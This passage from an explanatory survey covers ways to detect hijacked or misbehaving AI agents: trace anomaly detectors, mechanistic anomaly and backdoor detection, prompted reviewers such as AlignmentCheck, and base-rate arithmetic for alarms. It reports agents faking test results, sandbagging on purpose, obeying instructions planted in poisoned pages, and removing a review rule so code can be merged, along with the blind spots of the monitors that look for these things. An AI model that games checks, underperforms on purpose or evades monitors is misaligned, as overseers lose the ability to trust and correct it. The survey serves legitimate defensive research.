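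In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) built an autoencoder for agents that generate screens of buttons and forms for a user. It compresses 18 features of a screen to 8 numbers in a middle layer, then tries to reconstruct the original features. It flags a screen if the error in this copy exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on harmless training screens. With only 4 numbers in the middle layer, the network copied harmless screens so poorly that the threshold was useless. With 16, it copied the attacks well too. Uddin and Hajira therefore needed examples of attacks to settle on 8, although they didn't train the network on any.

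### Trajectory Guard and the order of steps

These methods score a fixed-length list of numbers, but a trace is a sequence of varying length. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first averaged the embeddings of all the steps and gave the result to standard detectors. One wrong step barely changes the average, and the detectors performed poorly.

Advani's replacement is a recurrent autoencoder. It reads the embedded steps in order, compresses the whole sequence into 128 numbers and tries to reproduce the steps from them. A second network turns the user's request into another 128 numbers. The two train together on a hybrid loss,

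L = L_contrastive + 0.5 · L_reconstruction.

The reconstruction part is the copying error, which teaches the network how steps ordinarily follow one another. The contrastive part teaches it which traces belong to which requests. For an encoded request t, the trace s⁺ that belongs to it and a trace s⁻ that belongs to some other request, it has the form

max(0, d(t, s⁺) − d(t, s⁻) + 1),

where d is distance. This falls to zero once the right trace is closer to the request than the wrong one by a margin of 1. A request to pay a printing bill should end up near traces that pay bills and far from traces that send out payroll files.

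All 5,752 training traces were good. The mismatched pairs, however, are constructed examples of a wrong plan, and the detector depends heavily on them. Its F1 on validation data was 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone, 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, and 0.92 with both. Advani also used constructed failures to set the threshold, having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good traces and choosing the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the results. Most of the comparison below uses test anomalies made in the same way, which favours a detector tuned on such anomalies.

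| Detector | F1 | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| Autoencoder on averaged steps | 0.69 | not given |
| One-class support vector machine on averaged steps | 0.55 | not given |
| Isolation forest on averaged steps | 0.53 | under 1 ms |

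A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the ordinary data. The autoencoder in the table is variational, which means it adds randomness to the middle layer. Trajectory Guard's score of 0.92 is an average of 0.88 on plans written in plain language and 0.94 on structured tool calls. It roughly matched the judges in about a twentieth of the time, but the judges were small or old models, and current ones would probably do better.

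F1 scores look high when anomalies are common. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that anomalies made up 45.5% of this test set. A detector that flagged every trace would have had an F1 of 0.63, and both the isolation forest and the support vector machine scored lower. The isolation forest's precision was 0.43, so a trace it flagged was no more likely to be anomalous than one picked at random. The averaging probably contributed more to this poor result than the isolation forest did, since the same method reached an AUROC of 0.82 on Uddin and Hajira's hand-made features.

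Advani also tested the detector on failures that did not come from GPT-5. It flagged 86% of 3,802 traces from a security benchmark called RAS-Eval and 92% of the failure logs in Who&When. Neither collection contained a harmless trace, so the detector's false alarm rate on them is unknown, and an unfamiliar log format alone might have raised every score. F1 also fell from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more, because 128 numbers can't hold a long sequence and the network then reproduces even valid traces badly.

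### Rules learned from past traces

Another approach turns past traces into explicit rules about which tools follow which, and under what conditions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did this for an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. For example, when a patient reports ankle pain and low mood, the agent looks up the accepted symptom keywords, uses another tool to find which departments fit, and fetches checklists from orthopaedics and then psychiatry. In another session it might visit psychiatry first, and a detector that memorised whole sequences would treat that as new.

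TraceAegis therefore breaks the traces into smaller units. It first sets each tool's level to the earliest position where the tool appears in any trace, then lowers the levels until they are consistent across all traces. Orthopaedics and psychiatry end up on the same level. The session then splits into two units, "keywords, departments, orthopaedics" and "keywords, departments, psychiatry", whichever checklist came first.

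A language model next records the condition under which each unit occurred, such as "knee pain" for a visit to orthopaedics. It merges the conditions of units that use the same tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for that visit. To check a new trace, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and flags it if any unit is absent from the history. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the conditions with the learned rules. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat clinic fails this check on conditions, even though it passes the check on order.

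Liu and colleagues tested the hospital agent and a second agent that files purchase requests. Each agent had 300 abnormal sessions, half with a sequence of calls that never occurs in normal use and half with a familiar sequence but the wrong content. The table gives the F1 scores of five language models, first judging traces on their own and then within TraceAegis.

| Model | Hospital, alone | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
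|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. The most striking gain was on familiar sequences with the wrong content, where GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 on its own and 130 with the learned rules. Much of the gain comes from splitting traces into units. Without splitting, F1 on the hospital agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3, because the rules for different departments were mixed together. The false alarm rate varied widely between models. The published precision and accuracy imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of harmless hospital sessions with DeepSeek-V3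 and about 36% with Gemma.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Security staff changed the order of the stages, for example by making the agent write its report before it had verified anything, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 such changes. The study gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

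All three agents followed a set procedure, which keeps their units stable. An office agent that accepts any request gives a detector far less to learn. In the invoice session, if the history contained "pay, then send mail", the detector would accept the order of step 4, and only a condition on the recipient could catch the step. The history also has to be free of anomalies, because a new trace can add permitted relations between tools but never remove one.

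Other methods don't use a language model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) merges a collection of traces into one finite-state machine, a map of which step can directly follow which, using only positive examples. On twelve public datasets, these machines had between 7 and 43 states, took milliseconds to build and reproduced held-out traces almost perfectly (a fitness of at least 0.997 out of 1). That suggests they would raise few false alarms about the order of calls, but it isn't evidence about how many anomalies they would miss, because a machine that allowed every order would score 1. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) draws on older research on system-call sequences to build a firewall for agents with structured workflows.

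### The price of having no labels

Uddin and Hajira compared supervised and unsupervised detectors on the same 800 screens, 200 of which contained an attack. The supervised detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 3,200 screens, no labels | 87 of 200 | 28 of 600 | 0.82 |
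| Autoencoder | 2,400 harmless screens | 147 of 200 | 39 of 600 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 3,200 labelled screens | 148 of 200 | 3 of 600 | 0.95 |

At these thresholds, the random forest, which was trained on labels, caught one more attack than the autoencoder and raised 36 fewer false alarms. If 2% of real screens contained attacks, roughly one in five of the autoencoder's alarms would be true, compared with three in four of the random forest's. The isolation forest was at a disadvantage because a quarter of the screens it trained on were attacks. None of the detectors handled a button labelled "View invoice" that deletes an account well, because altering one button barely changes features computed over a whole screen. Uddin and Hajira still consider the autoencoder more practical, because an operator can train it on the first day and switch to a supervised detector once enough labelled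 incidents have accumulated. Their data were synthetic, and they did not test an attacker who knew the features.

The gap was wider in a larger comparison. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents that solve escape-room puzzles together. A program labelled each step automatically by checking it against the right answer, and about 20% of the 17,180 steps were wrong. The best detector trained only on correct steps had an AUROC of 0.70, and another scored 0.42, worse than guessing. With labels for 5% of the anomalies, the best score rose to 0.80, and with full labels it rose to 0.88.

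Errors that ruined a puzzle were often harder for detectors without labels to catch than errors that did no damage. This may be largely because a wrong answer to a sum has the same format and length as a right one. The hardest errors to detect were poor choices of which puzzle to attempt next, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across all detectors. Ma and colleagues studied mistakes rather than attacks, and a hijack may be easier to detect without labels when it brings in a new recipient or an unusual tool.

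### Unusual processing behind an ordinary output

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how a model produced an output and flags unusual processing, to try to catch cases where the output itself looks normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, set out the idea in 2022.

The central example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, with a model that predicts what the cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.) The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have replaced it with a fake, and the picture is the same in both cases. ARC proposes to collect cases in which the diamond certainly stayed, find an explanation of how the model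 arrives at its prediction in those cases, and test whether that explanation also accounts for its prediction in a new case.

Let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over a set D of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within D. This is different from looking for strange inputs, because a model can handle a strange input in the normal way or an innocent-looking one abnormally.

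ARC hopes the approach would expose a model that answers honestly in training only because honesty serves its plans, then starts to deceive once deployed. The internal cause of its answers would change even if each answer looked plausible. The proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. Experimenters have so far used simpler stand-ins, mostly measuring how far a model's activations are from its activations on trusted inputs.

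### EleutherAI's quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a broad test of such stand-ins at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to have two modes. Each model was to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from a list headed by "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway, when the name came from a list headed by "Bob". A detector had to tell from the model's internals which mode the model was in.

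The detectors learned only from trusted cases, which were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and twelve new names of each type. Earlier versions of these datasets had a single name for each mode, so a detector could score well by recognising the name. With more names, detection became harder on most tasks.

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of internal feature:

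- the activations themselves, scored by Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor;
- attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if one altered each part of the network;
- probe shift, an estimate of how far such alterations would mislead a probe trained to predict the model's answers;
- the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, scored by counting active features that never appeared in the trusted data.

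They also tried a probe trained on common misconceptions and a measure of how much the answer shifted when they rephrased the question. These two were weak on Mistral, with average AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.51.

Results varied far more between tasks than between the better detectors. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
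| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama never learned the faulty mode for hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was nothing to detect. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard test answers were "false", a shift that affected every test case. Llama did learn the faulty mode for populations and sentiment, but the average detector still did little better than guessing.

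No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Mistral, for example, attribution scored by local outlier factor and combined across layers got 0.96 on sentence implication but 0.43 on sentiment. Changing the scoring rule didn't help much. On the same activations, the results of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with those of the sparse-autoencoder count. Attribution results correlated less with activation results, at 0.60, but a simple combination of the two was no better than either alone.

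Two results were more encouraging. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where both modes give the same answer, slightly above its 0.79 where they differ. It was therefore detecting something that the answer did not reveal, as the theory requires, although that could still have been the type of name in the prompt. The second result came from a detector that could also study the unlabelled test cases, looking for directions in which they varied more than the trusted ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. An operator could use it to review a batch of past sessions, but it can't catch the first harmful session as it happens. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, and warn that they could do no better than chance on real tasks.

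Activations have another weakness, which is that an attacker can craft inputs that set off harmful behaviour while the activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid them altogether. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights w and records how each change affects the model's loss ℓ, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given output. For a new input x with output ŷ and n trusted examples zᵢ, the score is

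A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr[ ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ].

If the new output depends on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, their losses rise and fall together when the weights change, and A(x) is high. A hidden mechanism must be in parts of the weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary tests would expose it. Changing those parts alters the loss on the suspicious output but not on the trusted ones, so A(x) is low.

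Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that researchers train into a model and activate with a trigger such as a particular phrase. In language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including in models built to disguise their activations. The method needs the model's weights and has to evaluate each output under many altered versions of them, so it is poorly suited to checking every tool call as it happens.

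## Language models as reviewers with written instructions

A prompted reviewer is a general-purpose language model that judges traces from written instructions, without being trained for the task. The judges that Advani timed against Trajectory Guard were of this kind. A prompted reviewer relies on a written description of harm instead of labelled traces, and on general knowledge from its training instead of a record of ordinary sessions, so it is neither a supervised nor an unsupervised detector. To flag the invoice session, it needs the general knowledge that payroll files are confidential and that paying a printing bill doesn't involve one. It doesn't need a record of an earlier theft or a thousand normal sessions for comparison.

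The company can therefore use a reviewer on the agent's first day, and can cover a new kind of harm by adding a sentence to the instructions. But the reviewer's general knowledge doesn't include local facts, so it can't distinguish the payroll bureau's address from a stranger's unless the trace or the instructions identify it. A reviewer becomes more like a supervised detector when its instructions include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). The examples act as labels, though they don't change the model's weights.

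### One review by AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck, the Meta monitor from the first section, is a language model prompted to check whether an agent has been hijacked. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of three safeguards for agents and calls it "still experimental". Of the other two, one scans incoming text for attacks and the other checks the code the agent writes for security flaws.

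The reviewer sees the user's objective, taken from the first message, and what the agent has written since, including its reasoning and tool calls. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news article about the release, names Llama 4 Maverick as the reviewer. The reviewer does not see the tools' results. This hides some errors from it, but it also keeps out planted text, since the reviewer is also a language model and might obey the same instruction that misled the agent.

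According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, the model is given a few-shot prompt to compare the agent's behaviour with the user's objective. The model writes an observation of what the agent did, then a thought about whether it fits the objective, and finally a conclusion, which is "true" if the agent seems compromised. Because the conclusion comes last, the model can draw on the observation and thought when writing it.

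Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* shows two reviews. In the first, an agent books an appointment and emails a confirmation as the user asked, then tries to attach a malicious file to the email. The reviewing model's reasoning is that the attachment is unrelated to the task, and its conclusion is "true". The session gets a score of 1.0, and the software flags it for a human decision. In the second, an agent fetches the user's latest message before it looks up a code repository. The model's conclusion is "false", the score is 0.0 and the agent may continue.

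AlignmentCheck can also run while the agent works. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a travel agent reads a poisoned blog and starts to summarise the user's chat history for an attacker. AlignmentCheck halts it there, before it sends anything. One positive verdict is enough to stop a session, so the session's score is the highest of its step verdicts,

f(τ) = max(v₁, …, vₘ),

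where vₜ is 1 if the reviewer flags step t and 0 if it doesn't. On Meta's private test data, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

When the reviewer returns only 0 or 1, moving the threshold θ changes nothing, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to change the instructions or the model. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar reviewer that returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold, for example at 0.7. The reviewer checks each tool call before it runs and each result after it arrives. Its criteria cover what to flag, such as a call unrelated to the request, and what to ignore, such as a clumsy but reasonable action.

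OpenAI tested several models as reviewers on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained something to flag. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught none at that rate. Its precision at 80% recall implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, so it probably gave its highest confidence score to more than 1% of the harmless conversations. If so, any threshold low enough to flag anything would exceed the 1% limit. At least some of the bad cases were easy to spot, such as one in which the agent looked up bank accounts when the user had asked for a meeting. Each review by the default model took about 1.5 seconds, which would add 45 seconds to a session of 30 calls if each call had to wait for approval.

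### How step errors add up

A reviewer that checks every step has a chance to make a mistake at every step. If it wrongly flags a share F of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless sessions that it flags is

1 − (1 − F)ᵐ,

where m is the number of steps. With F at 1% and 30 steps, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. With 100 steps it is 63%. To flag only 1% of harmless 30-step sessions, the reviewer could make no more than about one error in 3,000 steps.

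A reviewer's errors within a session are unlikely to be fully independent. If it misunderstands the request, it may object to every step that follows, which concentrates its false alarms in fewer sessions. With a 1% false alarm rate per step, the share of harmless 30-step sessions with at least one false alarm could be as low as 1%, if every step in the affected sessions were flagged, or as high as 30%, if no session had more than one false alarm.

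*AgentTracer* (2026) checks individual links in an agent's execution against the user's intent. In 100 sessions without attacks, it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate links, or 3.5%. A detector that made independent errors at that rate on each step would flag 66% of harmless 30-step sessions. The test sessions were much shorter, with about four links each, and *AgentTracer* attributes a suspicious action to an injection only if it can also trace a path from outside material to that action. It also flagged 25 links that manual review found to be real departures from the user's request. Sessions without an attacker are therefore not always harmless, and counting every flagged link in them as a false alarm would have overstated the false-alarm rate.

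Checking every step also gives the reviewer several chances to catch a long hijack. If it catches 60% of harmful steps and its misses are independent, it will flag 94% of sessions with three harmful steps. In the invoice session, it has only one chance because only one step is harmful.

Reviewing the whole trace once avoids accumulating errors from step-by-step review, but it can miss a single bad action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes task alignment, which means that the trajectory as a whole serves the user's objective, from action alignment, which means that each action does. If a cooking assistant suggests recipes as requested but also switches on the microphone to record the room, the session can have task alignment without action alignment. The same could be true of the invoice session, since the agent paid the bill and told Dana.

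Long traces are also harder to review. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a finding by Sam Martin and Fabien Roger that leading models miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions come after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Splitting the trace into chunks keeps each text to a manageable length and requires fewer verdicts than judging every step, but the reviewer may never see evidence from different chunks together.

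### METR's MALT dataset

METR split transcripts into chunks when it tested reviewers on MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts it published in October 2025. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR had begun to use prompted reviewers in its evaluations and had no reliable labels to check them against. It was mainly interested in reward hacking and in sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

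| Type of run | Number | How METR labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour without prompting | 171 | Searched existing runs, then reviewed each one |
| Misbehaviour on instruction | 1,505 | Told the model to misbehave, then reviewed each run |
| Harmless | 1,014 | Reviewed each run |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | Found no sign of misbehaviour, without a manual review |

To find natural cases, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and had models classify some transcripts. It found 103 cases of reward hacking but no severe sandbagging, so METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its work, refuse tasks, imitate a weaker model or otherwise underperform, without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so a second model rewrote phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to begin with "I want to". METR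 had the reasoning from ordinary runs edited the same way, so that a reviewer couldn't use signs of editing to identify the sandbagging.

METR estimates that 6% of the runs presumed harmless, or about 490, are mislabeled. That is nearly three times the number of known natural cases, so METR tested reviewers only on the runs that people had read.

Each reviewer received one chunk at a time, with the first five messages of the transcript repeated for context. The reward-hacking instruction listed five forms of cheating, such as rewriting tests to make them easier, and two things that aren't cheating, such as adding new tests. The reviewer wrote a reason and then a score from 0 to 10. METR also tried taking several yes-or-no votes and using the share of "yes" answers as the score, but this cost more and worked no better.

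The best reviewer, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The estimates are imprecise because there were few reward-hacking cases. For o4-mini, another reviewer, the AUROC for reward hacking could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

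Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect because deliberately poor work may look like an honest poor attempt. Rewriting the reasoning to be vague or to mix several languages had little effect.

Some of the reviewers' mistakes were oversights. In one task, an agent asked to make a program run faster replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so the program seemed very fast. A comment in the code called this a "performance trick". The o4-mini reviewer gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. The reviewers also seldom used scores between 0 and 10, which leaves an operator few useful thresholds to choose from.

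These tests may overstate how well the reviewers perform. The prompted sandbagging is often obvious, and METR warns that a capable model could imitate a weaker one so well that nobody could tell from a single transcript. METR considers good results on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. The main results also leave out runs with other kinds of misbehaviour. When METR included them, performance fell, especially for reward hacking, because reviewers told to look for one kind also flagged other kinds.

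### AI auditors a year later

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). It also added a second dataset of risky agent behaviour from real use. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

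The catch rate for reward hacking is higher than METR's 87%, but the catch rate for sandbagging has barely changed. The comparison is only a rough measure of progress because METR's reward hacking figure comes from few cases. Some sandbagging may leave no evidence in the transcript for a better model to find, which could explain why its catch rate has barely changed.

Hall and Thompson had also planned to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the transcripts. They think a different prompt would probably have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Unlike a classifier, which always returns a score, a prompted reviewer can refuse, and the operator then has to decide how to treat the session.

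Their conclusion depends on what an auditor is for. Where it is vital to catch nearly every case, they don't consider the models they tested a feasible solution, because catching more cases also means sorting through more false alarms. For estimating how common misbehaviour is, they find the models extremely useful. Errors matter less for that purpose because one can correct for them. If a reviewer with recall R and false-alarm rate F flags a share q of all sessions, then q = πR + (1 − π)F, and the base rate is

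π = (q − F) / (R − F).

If R is 0.87, F is 0.05, and the reviewer flags 9% of sessions, the estimated base rate is about 4.9%. The correction works only if R and F are the same in the new sessions as they were in testing.

Hall and Thompson took up the subject after METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 using models to analyse the evidence. METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A language model can be persuaded by a transcript in which an agent explains why its actions are reasonable. METR added that its methods would not have worked if the analysis agents had been deceptive.

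### Reward hacking and honest failure

An agent's score can be higher than its work deserves because the agent cheated or because it made honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are far more common, so a reviewer that treats every inflated score as cheating will raise many false alarms. In November 2026, Kezendirane published five experiments on whether reviewers can tell cheating from honest mistakes.

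The agent in these experiments matches orders with delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, and two of its tools let it cheat. It can remove unfinished orders from the list, or mark an order complete without recording any valid evidence for it. Suppose it has six orders and handles three correctly. Its score will be 100% whether it removes the other three from the list or makes honest mistakes in them and marks them complete.

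To label a session, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions, reversed any manipulation in the final state and recalculated the score. In the example, restoring the missing orders lowers the score to 50%, so removing them had inflated it. The honest session contains no manipulation to reverse, so its score stays at 100%.

Reviewers received one of three levels of evidence:

- A, the task and the agent's final report;
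- B, the same with the full log of actions and results;
- C, the same as B with a computed list of changes, showing for example what evidence the agent had recorded before it marked an order complete.

Level C nearly reveals the answer. The instructions also varied in how they defined manipulation. One version included only the two known tricks, while another included any action that raised the score without real progress and gave the two tricks as examples. The main comparison used 14 sessions in which an agent tried to cheat and 35 honest failures.

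| Reviewer and instruction | Cheating caught, B | Honest failures flagged, B | Cheating caught, C | Honest failures flagged, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two tricks | 10 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, any effect on score | not given | not given | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two tricks | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, any effect on score | 11 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Depending on the instruction, the Llama model either flagged more than half of the honest failures or missed most of the cheating. Gemini kept its false alarms low with both instructions. Its AUROC for separating cheating from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80 at level C with the broader instruction, compared with 0.64 for Llama. Gemini is also better at the task itself. When it acted as the agent, it completed 9 of 10 test sessions honestly, compared with 2 of 10 for Llama. This may not explain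 why it was the better reviewer, because the models differ in other ways too. With only 14 cases of cheating, Gemini's AUROC could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93.

The extra evidence at level C doubled Llama's false alarms, and Gemini caught less cheating with it than without it. In a separate set of sessions from a smaller agent, Llama flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes at level C with the two-trick instruction. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores can't explain the alarms. Llama seems to have flagged a large share of ordinary work whether or not it succeeded.

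Kezendirane then tested a trick that none of the instructions named. The agent adds orders that nobody asked for and completes them, which raises the share of completed orders. Gemini flagged none of 25 such sessions, even with the instruction that covered any effect on the score. Most of its explanations mentioned the extra work, but it didn't connect that work with the higher score. Llama, reading the full log with the two-trick instruction, flagged all 25 sessions and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But all of its explanations falsely described the agent as removing orders. The alarms were useful, but an analyst who checked the stated reason would have found it false and might have dismissed them.

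A simple program with one rule for each known trick did better than any of the models on those tricks, catching all 14 cases of cheating and wrongly flagging one honest failure. Kezendirane suggests pairing such rules with a reviewer whose response to unfamiliar tricks has been tested in advance. In these experiments, however, Gemini and the rules together caught none of the sessions with extra orders.

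## Setting the alarm threshold when harmful sessions are rare

Whichever detector a company uses, someone has to decide how high a session's score must be before a person reviews it. Harmful sessions are usually much rarer in real traffic than in the test collections described so far, so a threshold that does well on those collections can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

Suppose the company's agents now run 10,000 sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector.

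| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 18 | 12 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 200 | 10 |
| Precision | 8% | 55% |

The strict threshold misses six more harmful sessions a day and raises 190 fewer false alarms.

### From recall to precision

Precision is the probability that a session is harmful given that it set off an alarm. Bayes' rule gives

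P(harmful | alarm) = P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(alarm).

Here P(alarm | harmful) is the recall R and P(harmful) is the base rate π. Alarms come from harmful and harmless sessions, so P(alarm) is πR + (1 − π)F, where F is the false-alarm rate. Substituting these gives the formula from the first section, πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). The probability that an alarm is false has the same denominator, with (1 − π)F on top. Dividing one by the other leaves a simpler form:

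precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F.

An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of harm by R/F. In the fleet, those odds start at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The loose threshold multiplies them by 45, to 0.09, and the strict one by 600, to 1.2. For half of the alarms to be true, R/F has to reach 499. Improving recall alone can't achieve that, because even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

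*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. Its example was a small network that wrote 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be true. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true. The anomaly detectors in the studies that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates of at least 1 in 10,000.

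Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when harmful sessions are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8% of the fleet's sessions correctly. The company also learns little from the lack of an alarm. At the strict threshold, 99.92% of the sessions that pass are harmless, compared with 99.8% of all sessions.

The base rate also depends on what the detector scores. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem. If the fleet's sessions average 30 steps and each harmful session has one harmful step, 1 step in 15,000 is harmful. A detector that scored every step would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 30,000 to raise at most ten false alarms a day.

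Such low rates are hard to measure. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless test sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which in this fleet means 30 false alarms a day.

### How common serious misbehaviour is

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which counted cases of two behaviours in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model, Claude Opus 5, checked the sessions against a detailed rubric for each behaviour. In "overselling", the agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. In "monitor evasion", it weakens a check or a review without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.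 In one severe case, an agent removed the rule that required a reviewer's approval, merged its code and put the rule back.

| | SWE-chat, severe | SWE-chat, all cases | Transluce, severe | Transluce, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour describes the public dataset. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1% for each. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion in SWE-chat, which Transluce thinks may be because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break. The counts also come from a prompted reviewer whose recall is unknown. Transluce tried hard to avoid false positives and called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, so it probably missed some severe cases.

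A base rate of 2% is ten times that of the imaginary fleet, and most alarms would still be false. Suppose a reviewer catches 85% of the severe cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is close to the best results that METR measured on its MALT transcripts. Its precision would be

0.02 × 0.85 / (0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 26%.

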